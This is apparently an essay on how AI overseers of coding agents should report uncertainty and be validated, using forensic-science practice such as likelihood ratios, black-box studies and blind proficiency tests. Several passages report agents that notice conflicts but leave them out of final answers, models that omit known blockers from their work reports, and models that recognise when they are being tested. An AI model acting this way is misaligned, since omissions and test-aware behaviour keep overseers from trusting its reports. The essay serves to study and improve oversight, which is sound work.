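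The report should also describe the test conditions: which version of the agent wrote the labelled patches, which version of the overseer read them, what kind of bugs the patches addressed, and who decided which patches were good. A maintainer who knows that the labelled patches were all one-line fixes can give the rates less weight when reviewing a larger change.

### A report on the export patch

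If the overseer can test the export with a name containing both a comma and a quotation mark, it should do so before writing anything. The report below assumes it can run only the existing tests.

> Does the patch keep every customer name in its own column? The original tests all passed in a clean copy, which suggests that it does. My own reading, recorded first, suggests that it doesn't, because a name with both a comma and a quotation mark would break the row. No test contains such a name, so the conflict remains open. In trials on 500 good and 500 bad patches by this agent, this pair of findings occurred for 95 good and 60 bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.1). If 60% of the agent's patches work, this one has about a 70% chance of working. A new version of the agent would need new rates. I have not checked whether other code handles quotation marks. I recommend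 escalating this and exporting one such name before merging.

The recommendation is separate from the evidence because it also depends on how bad each outcome would be. At a 70% chance, the expected loss is about 3.0 for accepting the patch, 1.4 for rejecting it and 1 for escalating it. A maintainer who weighs the outcomes differently can still use the 70% to make her own decision.

### Forms of conclusion

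The same evidence can lead to several kinds of final statement, which leave different amounts of work to the reader.

| Form | Example for the export patch | What the reader must add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | "These findings are 1.6 times as probable if the patch works as if it does not" | Prior odds and costs | She takes 1.6 as the odds that the patch works |
| Probability | "The patch has a 70% chance of working" | Costs | She overlooks the prior odds behind it |
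| Verbal scale | "The findings slightly favour 'works'" | Prior odds, costs and the meaning of "slightly" | She reads the words differently from the writer |
| Plain verdict | "Fail" | Nothing | She can't separate weak evidence from caution |
| "Inconclusive" | "Inconclusive" | The reason | She can't tell balanced evidence from an unfinished review |

ENFSI lets examiners report a likelihood ratio, a verbal equivalent or both. The examiner must calculate the ratio before choosing the words, and the report must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) notes that examiners usually express the value of evidence in words, for instance by calling the findings "much more probable" under one hypothesis than another. The institute has used the likelihood-ratio approach in all its departments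 since 2010.

On ENFSI's verbal scale, a ratio of 50 counts as "moderate" support, 500 as "moderately strong" and 5,000 as "strong", according to Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*. These words describe only the evidence. With "moderate support" from a ratio of 50, the export patch would have a 99% chance of working if the starting odds were 1.5 to 1, but only a 5% chance if they were 1 to 1,000.

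Cuellar objects that an expert who states a probability has to choose the prior odds, which is the fact-finder's job. This objection is weaker for an overseer that has the agent's record and reports it openly. It still applies when the maintainer knows something the overseer doesn't, so the report should give the likelihood ratio and the prior odds as well as the resulting probability.

Plain verdicts can overstate the evidence. Swofford and Champod quote a 2017 committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which warned fingerprint examiners that words like "match" and "identification" "imply more than the science can sustain". The US Army's main forensic laboratory had stopped using "identification" in 2015. A US standard proposed in 2018 kept the word but redefined it as a likelihood ratio expressed without numbers. Jurors are unlikely to know the new definition,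 so the change may not help them much. A developer who redefines "pass" as "probably works" will probably have the same problem, because programmers may not know the new definition either.

A verdict of "inconclusive" is useful only if the overseer gives the reason. The findings might favour neither proposition, or the overseer might have been unable to run the tests or have run out of time, and the maintainer would respond differently to each. Even a well-explained "inconclusive" can favour one side, as it did in the cartridge-case study. The way a developer scores "inconclusive" also affects how often a model uses it.

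### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence. In Cuellar's example, a thief with red hair and brown eyes steals a purse in a city of two million people, 200 of whom fit that description. Police charge a man who fits it and lives nearby. A randomly chosen resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting the description. A prosecutor commits the fallacy if he concludes that the defendant has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. Based on the description alone, the defendant is one of 200 equally likely suspects, so the chance that he is innocent is 99.5%.

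A listener also commits the fallacy by mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. The two are equal only if the prior odds are 1 to 1. Here the likelihood ratio is about 10,000 and the prior odds are about 1 to 2 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 200. The man lived near the scene, which would raise the prior odds by an amount that somebody has to estimate.

Cuellar works through a harder case, adapted from a real one. A murdered man's jacket was missing a zipper pull, and a year later police found a matching one in the defendant's yard. A manufacturer had made 5 million zippers of that kind for the state. To get a likelihood ratio, Cuellar had to guess that non-matching pulls were 100 times as common, which gives a ratio of 101. If every pull in the state is equally likely to be the source, the posterior odds are still only about 1 to 5 million. That assumption seems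 too generous to the defendant, since a suspect's yard isn't a random place to find a zipper pull. But the example shows that a ratio of 101 can rest almost entirely on a guess, and readers won't know that unless the expert tells them.

The fallacy can occur together with a mistaken assumption of independence. At the trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died, the paediatrician Roy Meadow took a risk of about 1 in 8,500 for one cot death and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, and they may not have been, because siblings share genes and a home. The result also wasn't the chance that she was innocent. To find that, the court would have had to compare the probability of two natural deaths with that of two murders, which is also very low.

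An overseer can make the same error about tests. Suppose a suite passes 95% of good patches and 6% of bad ones. An overseer would be wrong to write "only 6% of bad patches pass this suite, so this patch has a 94% chance of working". If 60% of the agent's patches are good, the correct figure is 96%, so the error is harmless. If only 10% are good, the correct figure is 64%. An overseer that learned this wording with a good agent would keep reporting 94% after the agent got worse.

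### Bayes' rule in front of a jury

A listener who applies Bayes' rule correctly avoids the fallacy, so an expert might teach the jury the rule. The defence tried this in *R v Adams*, an English rape case from the 1990s. The DNA profile of the defendant, Denis Adams, matched the attacker's, and the prosecution put the chance of a random match at 1 in 200 million. The defence argued for 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million. All the other evidence favoured Adams. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37 and she thought he looked about forty. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend said he had spent the night with her.

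The size of the match probability mattered. If each of Britain's 60 million people were equally likely beforehand to be the attacker, the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million would give odds of 3.3 to 1 that the DNA came from Adams, while a figure of 1 in 2 million would give odds of 1 to 30. Even with the prosecution's figure, Adams would be more likely innocent than guilty if the other evidence had a combined likelihood ratio below 0.3.

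Peter Donnelly, a statistician at Oxford, explained Bayes' theorem to the jury, and the judge said they could use it if they wished. The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told the jurors what to do if they didn't want to use the theorem. At the retrial, experts from both sides wrote a questionnaire for the jurors. They could estimate how likely the victim would be to say Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he wasn't, then write their answers in boxes and combine them with a formula. The jury convicted him again. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but strongly criticised the use of Bayes' theorem in front of juries.

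The court's guidance replaced the formula with a count of the people who would match. If the match probability is 1 in 20 million, the judge should explain that about two or three other people in Britain would also match, and that the jury must decide from the other evidence whether the defendant is the guilty one. The count contains the same information as the likelihood ratio but makes the fallacy harder to commit. However, it leaves jurors to weigh the DNA against the other evidence by intuition, which the questionnaire was meant to help them do.

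The criticism concerned jurors, so it is no reason for an overseer to avoid Bayes' rule in its calculations. But it does suggest a better wording for the maintainer: "Of every 100 patches by this agent with these two findings, about 70 work." Like the court's count, this sentence is accurate only for cases like those it is based on. The figure of 1 in 200 million did not allow for close relatives, and Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested.

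### What readers understand

Cuellar reports that there is no consensus on which of these forms is best, partly because it is unclear how readers interpret them, and that lay people can find likelihood ratios hard to understand. Swofford and Champod note that lay fact-finders often find probabilistic reports harder to interpret than categorical ones. In a survey they cite, fingerprint examiners who opposed probabilistic reporting worried most that defence lawyers would misuse it to create doubt and that jurors would not understand it.

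A reader can easily read a statement such as "These prints match" and still misunderstand it, because it implies more certainty than the examiner has. The findings about jurors may not apply to programmers, who are used to numbers and can ask the overseer for the raw counts. Researchers could easily test this by giving maintainers the same finding in different forms and comparing their merge decisions.

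### Matching the form to its recipient

Until someone runs such a test, the choice has to depend on what each recipient does with the conclusion. These recommendations are inferences from the forensic material.

A human reviewer needs the specific flaw first, because she can check it directly. A probability given as a count helps her judge how urgent the check is. The likelihood ratio and prior odds can follow, so she can use them if she knows something about the agent that the overseer doesn't. A verbal label adds little if the number is already there.

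An automatic gate needs a probability to compare with a threshold. The developer must also decide in advance what the gate does with inconclusive cases, such as denying the command or asking a person. The reasons should go into the log so that people can investigate mistakes.

No one reads a training reward, so any doubt is lost unless it changes the number. A reward of 1 or 0 for the export patch would treat it as certainly good or certainly bad. A reward of 0.70 would be right on average if that probability is well calibrated. However, the agent's share of good patches changes as it learns, so prior odds of 1.5 soon become outdated. The overseer should instead report the likelihood ratio and let the training system combine it with current prior odds. The developer could also leave unsettled patches out of training, but then the agent would learn less from the difficult ones.

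### Agents that notice a conflict and don't report it

All of these forms depend on the overseer mentioning the conflict. Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false tool content. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined at which stage such doubts disappear. They define "epistemic humility" as an agent's willingness to recognise, act on and communicate uncertainty, and measure it in three parts.

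- Identify. A GPT-5 judge reads everything before the final answer and looks for a specific conflict or a specific missing fact. Naming a conflict requires both sides, such as one source that gives 1969 and another that gives 1971. The score is the F1 of these detections over tasks with and without a conflict, so an agent that sees conflicts everywhere also loses marks.
- Solve. Among the runs where the agent noticed a problem, this is the share in which it then made a new tool call, never repeated an identical call, and finished properly. It measures the attempt and not whether the attempt worked.
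- Escalate. Among the conflict tasks that the agent got wrong, this is the share of final answers that told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. "I'm not certain" or "please verify" doesn't count.

The agents ran in four harnesses (software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps): Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with an 8-billion-parameter model, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5 (the paper's appendix says GPT-5.2), and Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5. One set of tasks supplied two passages that contradicted each other. Three others came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, benchmarks that require several steps of searching or calculation. Sun and colleagues chose questions from these benchmarks on which the model had a wrong belief and kept it when asked again, so that a successful search would contradict it.

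The gap between noticing a conflict and reporting it was largest for Claude Code on BrowseComp. It scored 90.0% on Identify and answered 55.2% of the 116 conflict questions correctly, but it mentioned a specific conflict in none of its about 52 wrong answers. On MoNaCo, Claude Code mentioned one in 13.9% of its wrong answers and GPT-5 in 1.6%. The small Nemotron model was usually much less accurate, but it mentioned a specific conflict in 38.8% of its wrong answers on MoNaCo and 41.0% on BrowseComp.

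Across all combinations of agent and benchmark, higher accuracy went with less escalation. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve in which the escalation rate falls from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. This is weak evidence that capability itself reduces escalation, since there were only five agents and, apart from the two Qwen agents, they differed in harness as well as model. Some combinations also contain very few errors. For example, Claude Code's 50% escalation rate on GAIA comes from about two wrong answers.

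In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the correct answer most often first appeared in the first tenth of the steps, so the agents had plenty of time to follow it up. An overseer reading a long log could similarly see the decisive line early and forget it by the time it writes its verdict.

The judging is imperfect. On 50 final answers chosen to include many difficult ones, three people agreed with each other 85.3% of the time on Escalate, and the GPT-5 judge agreed with their majority 72.0% of the time. GPT-5's score of zero on Identify for GAIA may also be weak evidence of what it noticed, because a judge can score only the reasoning in the log.

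### The humility prompt

Sun and colleagues then added a short passage to each agent's instructions. They told the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different answer, to name what disagreed with what, and to state any remaining uncertainty in its final answer. They also told it that expressing uncertainty honestly was not a failure, but that it still had to give an answer. The table shows results for the conflict tasks without and with this passage.

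| Agent and benchmark | Escalate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MoNaCo | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MoNaCo | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |
| Nemotron, MoNaCo | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp | about 3% → 30.8% | 29.4% → 23.5% |
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 0.0% → 3.9% | 55.2% → 56.0% |
| Nemotron, BrowseComp | 41.0% → 47.3% | 8.3% → 7.0% |

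Accuracy fell in nine of the fifteen combinations of agent and benchmark, including all five on MoNaCo. It also fell on MoNaCo tasks chosen as controls, where GPT-5 dropped from 50.2% to 37.3%, so the drop was not limited to questions with a conflict. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the differences between prompted and unprompted runs could be due to chance. Nemotron's unchanged 38.8% is odd, given how far its accuracy dropped.

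Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a silent error is. GPT-5 had 261 conflict tasks on MoNaCo. With the added passage, its wrong answers that didn't mention the conflict fell from roughly 180 to 80, but it also lost about 18 correct answers. (These counts are approximate because MoNaCo gives partial credit for numbers.) A developer might accept that if an undetected mistake is ten times as bad as an escalation.

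But Escalate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added a specific doubt to every answer would score 100%. That overseer would be useless, since the maintainer would have to check everything. To judge the prompt, a developer would also need to know how many correct answers came with a specific doubt.

### Why models leave doubt out

Scoring is one plausible cause. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from admitting doubt, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing pays only when

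p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, the same threshold the overseer uses for accepting a patch.

The incentive is weaker when a model can give an answer and a warning together. Sun and colleagues point out that a run that flags a conflict typically scores no higher than one that commits confidently to the same answer. The warning then doesn't lower the score, but training doesn't reward the model for adding it either. They offer scoring as a possible explanation but did not test it. The success of the humility prompt is consistent with this explanation, because it shows that the models could describe their doubts when asked.

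The required format may explain some of the failures to escalate. Many benchmark questions call for a single name or number, and the judge counted every bare answer as a failure to escalate, so a model that followed the format exactly would score zero on those questions, however it had learned to treat doubt. An overseer that may return only "pass" or "fail" also has no way to report doubt.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the increase appeared in two tests, where the obstacle could be something like a missing file. Extra instructions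 in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary work could differ from these results.

An overseer could, for example, fail to report that a test suite never started. "I found no faults" would then be true but useless as evidence. Instructions help, but they can also reduce accuracy, as the humility prompt did, so a developer would have to check both effects.

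Sun and colleagues suggest three other remedies, all untested. Harnesses could give the agent an explicit action for abstaining or escalating, so that a doubt raised early is not lost by the end. Benchmarks could stop rewarding a confident wrong answer more than an honest admission of uncertainty. Training could reward individual steps as well as the final answer, and they have released their step-by-step judgments for this purpose.

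A developer can also have a program enforce disclosure instead of leaving it to the model. In the patch case, a program already holds the blind verdict and the test result. It could add a sentence about the conflict whenever the two differ, and block any report with an empty "not checked" field. The overseer might fill that field with boilerplate, so a fresh copy of the overseer should compare the finished report with the log, much as ISO's standard includes a review of reports and case records. The developer could test this arrangement by removing a file that the tests need and counting how many reports mention that it is missing.

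## Testing and training the overseer together with its tools

The separate error rates of the test suite and the overseer's own reading don't determine how often the two together will let a bad patch through. In the patch case, each passes 30% of bad patches. The share that both pass could be anywhere from zero, if they never miss the same patch, to 30%, if they always do. Independent errors would give 9%, and the dependent version of the case gave 18%. The combined error rate also depends on the rule for settling conflicts, which determines the outcome when only one of them rejects a patch. The developer therefore has to test the overseer, its tools and its conflict rules together on the same labelled patches.

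Fingerprint work shows how badly a test of one part can mislead. CSAFE (2025), a US centre for forensic statistics, reports on examiners who used a fingerprint search system. When the search returned the right person, the examiners made no false identifications and missed only two matches, so a test of the examiners alone would have found them nearly perfect. But when they worked with the search system, they wrongly concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match in the database.

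### Black-box studies

A black-box study gives examiners items whose origin the researchers know, and records their conclusions without asking how they reached them. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) explains that such a study treats training, experience, technology and procedure as a single unit. An FBI committee recommended the approach in 2006, after the Madrid misidentification, because it tests examiners and their methods together.

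The study that followed was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To find difficult non-matching pairs, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for lookalikes. Software showed the crime-scene print first, and the examiner had to decide whether it was usable before seeing the other print. Some prints had no match in the set, so examiners could not work by elimination.

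Fingerprint examiners declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different fingers (the false positive rate) and ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger (the false negative rate). Five examiners made all six false positives, and no two made the same one, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught them. A second copy of the same overseer would offer much less protection.

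A successor study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), tested 156 examiners on prints from a newer and larger FBI search system. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports totals of 2,830 responses on matching pairs and 11,394 on non-matching pairs. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

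| Response | Same finger | Different fingers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | about 300 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| Print has no value | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | 0.06 |

These percentages include prints that examiners judged useless, which the 2011 rates leave out. Without those prints, the false positive rate is still between 0.2% and 0.3%, and the false negative rate is about 5%. The study found no evidence that the larger database had made false identifications more common.

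One participant made most of the false identifications, so the ratio of 300 understates the value of a typical examiner's identification and greatly overstates the value of that participant's. Errors were similarly concentrated in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, where about 80% of the 173 participants made no false positive or false negative errors and a small group made most of the errors. An average describes an AI overseer better than it describes a group of human examiners, because every copy of the overseer is the same model.

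In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called for similar studies in other forensic disciplines. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, PCAST wanted evidence that a method is accurate, repeatable and reproducible, and suggested black-box studies for methods that depend on subjective decisions.

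### Scoring "inconclusive"

The low error rates in these studies depend on how researchers score "inconclusive" answers. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, rescored the 2011 fingerprint data three ways.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as correct | 0.1% | 7.5% |
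| Left out | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Counts as an error | 21% | 55% |

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review the dispute over whether an inconclusive answer can be an error. Dror and Scurich would count it as one when the evidence was good enough for a conclusion. Arkes and Koehler reply that "inconclusive" makes no claim about where the prints came from, so it can't be right or wrong. *How to make better forensic decisions* adds the objection that answering "inconclusive" lets examiners set aside the cases where they would be least accurate, which leaves mostly easy cases in the validation data.

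Swofford and colleagues agree with Arkes and Koehler on this point, but they conclude that two error rates can't describe a method with three possible results. A method that always returns "inconclusive" is useless, even though it never makes an error. They recommend publishing how often each result occurs for matching and for non-matching pairs. In their example, two methods have identical error rates, but the first returns "inconclusive" four times as often for non-matching pairs, and the second four times as often for matching pairs. An "inconclusive" result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 from the first method and 4 from the second.

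They also ask whether the examiner followed the method. If the prints met the method's written criteria for a conclusion, "inconclusive" was inappropriate, whether or not they came from the same source.

Luby and Kadane look instead at who gives the inconclusive answers. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the others never do, the examiners are the cause. If all eight give that answer on the same one of four items, the item is the cause. Real data fall in between, so they attribute to the examiners a share equal to

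examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance),

where each variance measures how much the rate of inconclusive answers differs between examiners or between items. A developer could use the same calculation to compare several overseers on one set of patches.

The dependent version of the patch case shows why a developer needs the full table. Under the thresholds used earlier, the system accepts no patches, escalates all those that pass the tests and rejects the rest.

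| Patch | Accept | Escalate | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Bad | 0% | 30% | 70% |

This system's error rates look excellent because it never accepts a bad patch and rejects only 5% of good ones, but it sends 69% of all patches to a human. Good patches are 3.17 times as likely as bad ones to be escalated, and a maintainer who treats every escalated patch as probably broken would be wrong 83% of the time.

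### Blind tests in normal work

Participants in a black-box study know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. A blind proficiency test avoids this by hiding cases with known answers among real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on announced ones. Announced tests may also be too easy, according to *Blind testing in firearms*.

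Hundl and colleagues describe the programme that the Houston Forensic Science Center began in 2015. Quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a case with a false name and a plausible address. They prepare evidence with a known answer and send it through the police property room, with a request in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. The target is for these invented cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly work.

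By the end of 2018, the staff had submitted 973 blind samples and the analysts had finished 901. The analysts recognised 51 as tests. Clues included handwriting on forms that was too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gave a gift card for each correct detection and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. It then used the analysts' reasons to make the next cases more realistic.

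The laboratory rated all 901 results as satisfactory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because a case still counted as satisfactory if a fingerprint search left the true donor off its list of candidates, so a search failure like the one CSAFE reported would never appear as an error. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. In one case, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

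Ulery and colleagues would have preferred an unannounced study, but they thought it might not be feasible for agencies that handle physical evidence. They expected it to be easier where all the work is electronic, as an overseer's is. The following steps, inferred from forensic practice, show how a blind test could work in code review.

1. Collect old patches whose quality has since become clear, both good and bad.
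2. Restore the project to its state at the time, and put the patch in the normal queue with an ordinary author, date and description.
3. Let the overseer use its usual tools and rules, but intercept the decision so that a bad patch can't reach the product.
4. Score the final decision. If a tool failed and the overseer didn't notice, count that as an error of the system.
5. Recheck the answer key whenever the overseer disagrees with it.

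An overseer that reviews 2,000 patches a month would get 100 known cases each month at Houston's 5% rate. If half are bad, the developer would collect 500 bad cases in ten months.

Models can recognise tests too, as OpenAI saw with GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer could mix known cases with real ones and ask a fresh copy of the overseer to pick out the tests and explain its choices, much as Houston does with its gift cards. If the copy does better than chance, the known cases need more work. With patches from public projects, the model may also have seen the later fix during training.

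### Measures for the whole system

Raw agreement is the most common way to report how well an AI judge performs, but it can be nearly meaningless. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), agents answered questions about code, and a program marked an answer as "grounded" if every file path, identifier and number in it had appeared in a tool's output. An AI judge read the same logs and decided whether they supported every claim in the answer. The program and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the logs.

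But the program called only 20.9% of the answers grounded, and the judge only 6.4%. Two raters who gave verdicts at random, at those rates, would agree with probability

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two raters achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

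A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to the imbalance between the two verdicts, and conclude that the judge treats the program's condition as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures contradict that conclusion. If the judge had accepted only answers that the program also accepted, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of the logs. They agreed on 77.6%, which implies that both accepted the same answer in only about 2.5% of logs, so the program rejected most of the answers that the judge accepted. A table of all four combinations of verdicts would have shown this. Kappa alone doesn't show which rater was stricter, or whether either was right.

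A pass rate needs correcting as well. In the patch case, 69% of patches pass the tests, although only 60% are good. If p is the true share of good patches, then

observed pass rate = p × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − p) × false pass rate,

and solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − false pass rate) = (0.69 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.60.

The correction matters when a developer compares two agents. If 75.5% of a second agent's patches pass, it appears to lead the first by 6.5 points, but 70% of its patches are good, so its true lead is 10 points. The corrected figures are only as reliable as the error rates used to compute them. If the false pass rate was estimated from 50 bad patches and could lie between 19% and 44%, the first agent's true share of good patches could be anywhere from 66% down to 49%. The error rates must also hold for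 the agent being evaluated.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) can score the complete system as well as the single signals it was used for earlier. Lower scores are better, and a system that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1 scores 1. The scores below are for the patch case.

| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.63 |
| Tests and reading, if their errors were independent | 0.52 |
| Tests and reading with dependent errors, separate ratios multiplied | 0.62 |
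| Tests and reading with dependent errors, ratios from joint counts | 0.58 |

A developer who tested the two signals separately would expect 0.52 but get 0.62, so the overseer's reading would add almost nothing to the tests. Counting how often each combination of the two signals occurs on the same patches recovers part of the loss without changing the overseer or the tests.

### AI judges against programmatic checks

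Three studies from 2026 compared AI judges with programs that check the same work. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in desktop applications such as browsers and office tools. A hard-coded verifier read the application's internal state, while an AI judge read the agent's log and looked at selected screenshots. The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. Some mistakes barely show on a screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones.

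The verifier had an advantage, though, because Wei and colleagues had already used an AI evaluator to find its faults. They ran 450 practice tasks, and the verifier and the evaluator disagreed on 159. The verifier was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68. The verifier's agreement with humans was 85.2% before the repairs, only about six points above the judge's 79.2%, and 94.1% afterwards. The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, for example because success depended on how a diagram looked. The results therefore favour using both a program and an AI judge, and treating each disagreement as a reason to inspect the checker as well as the work.

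*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six AI judges score sequences of tool calls written by five models, one of which, GPT-5.4, was also a judge. A program scored the same sequences against a known correct one, and the study measured how closely the judges' scores matched the program's. Verma and colleagues report that all six judges ended up between 77% and 82% on this measure, whatever their size, when the requests were hard and the judges had no reference answer. The full results vary more, from 69% for the weakest writer's sequences to 85% for the strongest open model's. But for any one writer, the six judges were always within about four points of each other, so a larger judge would have helped little.

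A jury of all six judges did no better than the best single judge, which suggests they made the same mistakes. Letting one judge reason before its verdict changed its score by at most 0.3 points. Part of the ceiling came from instructing judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised the scores by 4.1 to 5.6 points for the two weakest writers and by at most one point for the others.

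Showing the judges the correct reference sequence helped some of them but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3.9 points. Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the judge penalises any valid sequence that differs from the reference. As a control, they swapped in a reference from an unrelated task, and Gemini's scores on medium and hard requests were exactly the same as with the right one. A judge that compared sequences closely with the reference should have done much worse with the wrong one, so the mere presence of a reference may have made Gemini stricter.

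The program was also an imperfect standard. In a check of 120 records, it agreed with a human on 92.7% of scores overall but only 82.5% of scores for input structure, because it penalised harmless extras.

Judges with the same tools as the checker did far better. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) asked agents to modify antibodies under strict requirements, such as limits on electric charge. Programs checked each requirement, and six AI judges with the same measuring tools made the same checks on 1,900 items each. Five judges matched the programs on every item they judged, although one of them refused 12% of the requests. The sixth caught every violation but also raised some false alarms, so 94.6% of its objections were right.

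Alpman and colleagues point out that the tools could measure all of these requirements. The result shows that judges can run the right tool and report its answer accurately. It doesn't show that they could detect a faulty tool, because the same fault would mislead both the judge and the program. Meeting the requirements also didn't ensure a better antibody. When the designing agents had tools, they followed their instructions more often, but fewer of their designs improved the predicted binding.

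The contrast between the three studies suggests that access to the right evidence matters more than the judge's size. However, the tasks differed so much that confirming this would require an experiment that tests the same judge on the same work with and without the tools.

### Training an overseer to use its tools

Reinforcement learning can teach a judge when to call a tool. TIR-Judge, a 2025 judge trained this way to run code, had mixed results against reasoning-only judges in the survey by You and colleagues. The reasoning-only judges were different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the tool.

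Training can also reward the procedure an agent follows, as Elkoussy and Perez showed with agents that were not judges. They wrote rules about the order and content of tool calls, gave each rule a weight, and scored a run as

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 small exercises. Half of its reward came from compliance, and the rest from answering correctly and matching a reference solution closely. On two kinds of task left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 62.8% to 80.3%. The tools only did arithmetic and the study covered only one small model, so the gains may not carry over to a large overseer.

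Several steps of the procedure for overseers are rules that a program can check. For example, it can check that the overseer recorded a verdict before opening the test results, without judging the verdict itself. It can also enforce the rule during a review. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a forbidden call and explained why, but let the agent repeat it, compliance improved in five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four of the seven.

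An overseer should not be rewarded for compliance alone, because it could learn to follow the procedure and still reach the wrong verdict. One untrained model in the study scored 87% on compliance but answered 43% of the tasks correctly, while another scored 74% on compliance and answered 94% correctly.

A reward can also encourage calibration. Suppose the overseer reports a probability p that a patch works, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let the reward be

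1 − (p − y)².

If the true chance is q, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the expected reward is highest when p = q. For a patch with a 70% chance of working, reporting 70% earns an average reward of 0.79, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. If the reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct, the overseer would have no reason to distinguish 70% from 99%.

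Another advantage of training on Cllr is that it scores likelihood ratios and gives good and bad patches equal weight, so the result doesn't depend on how many of the current agent's patches are good. Either reward should apply both to the overseer's blind reading and to its final judgment after using its tools. The mathematics guarantees only the incentive, so experiments would have to test whether an overseer trained this way stays calibrated on new work.

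These rewards also need correct labels. If the labels come from a program that is sometimes wrong, as Wei and colleagues' verifiers were before they were repaired, the overseer learns to predict the program's output, including its mistakes. Verma and colleagues leave for future work whether the weaknesses they found in judges carry over when judges supply training rewards.

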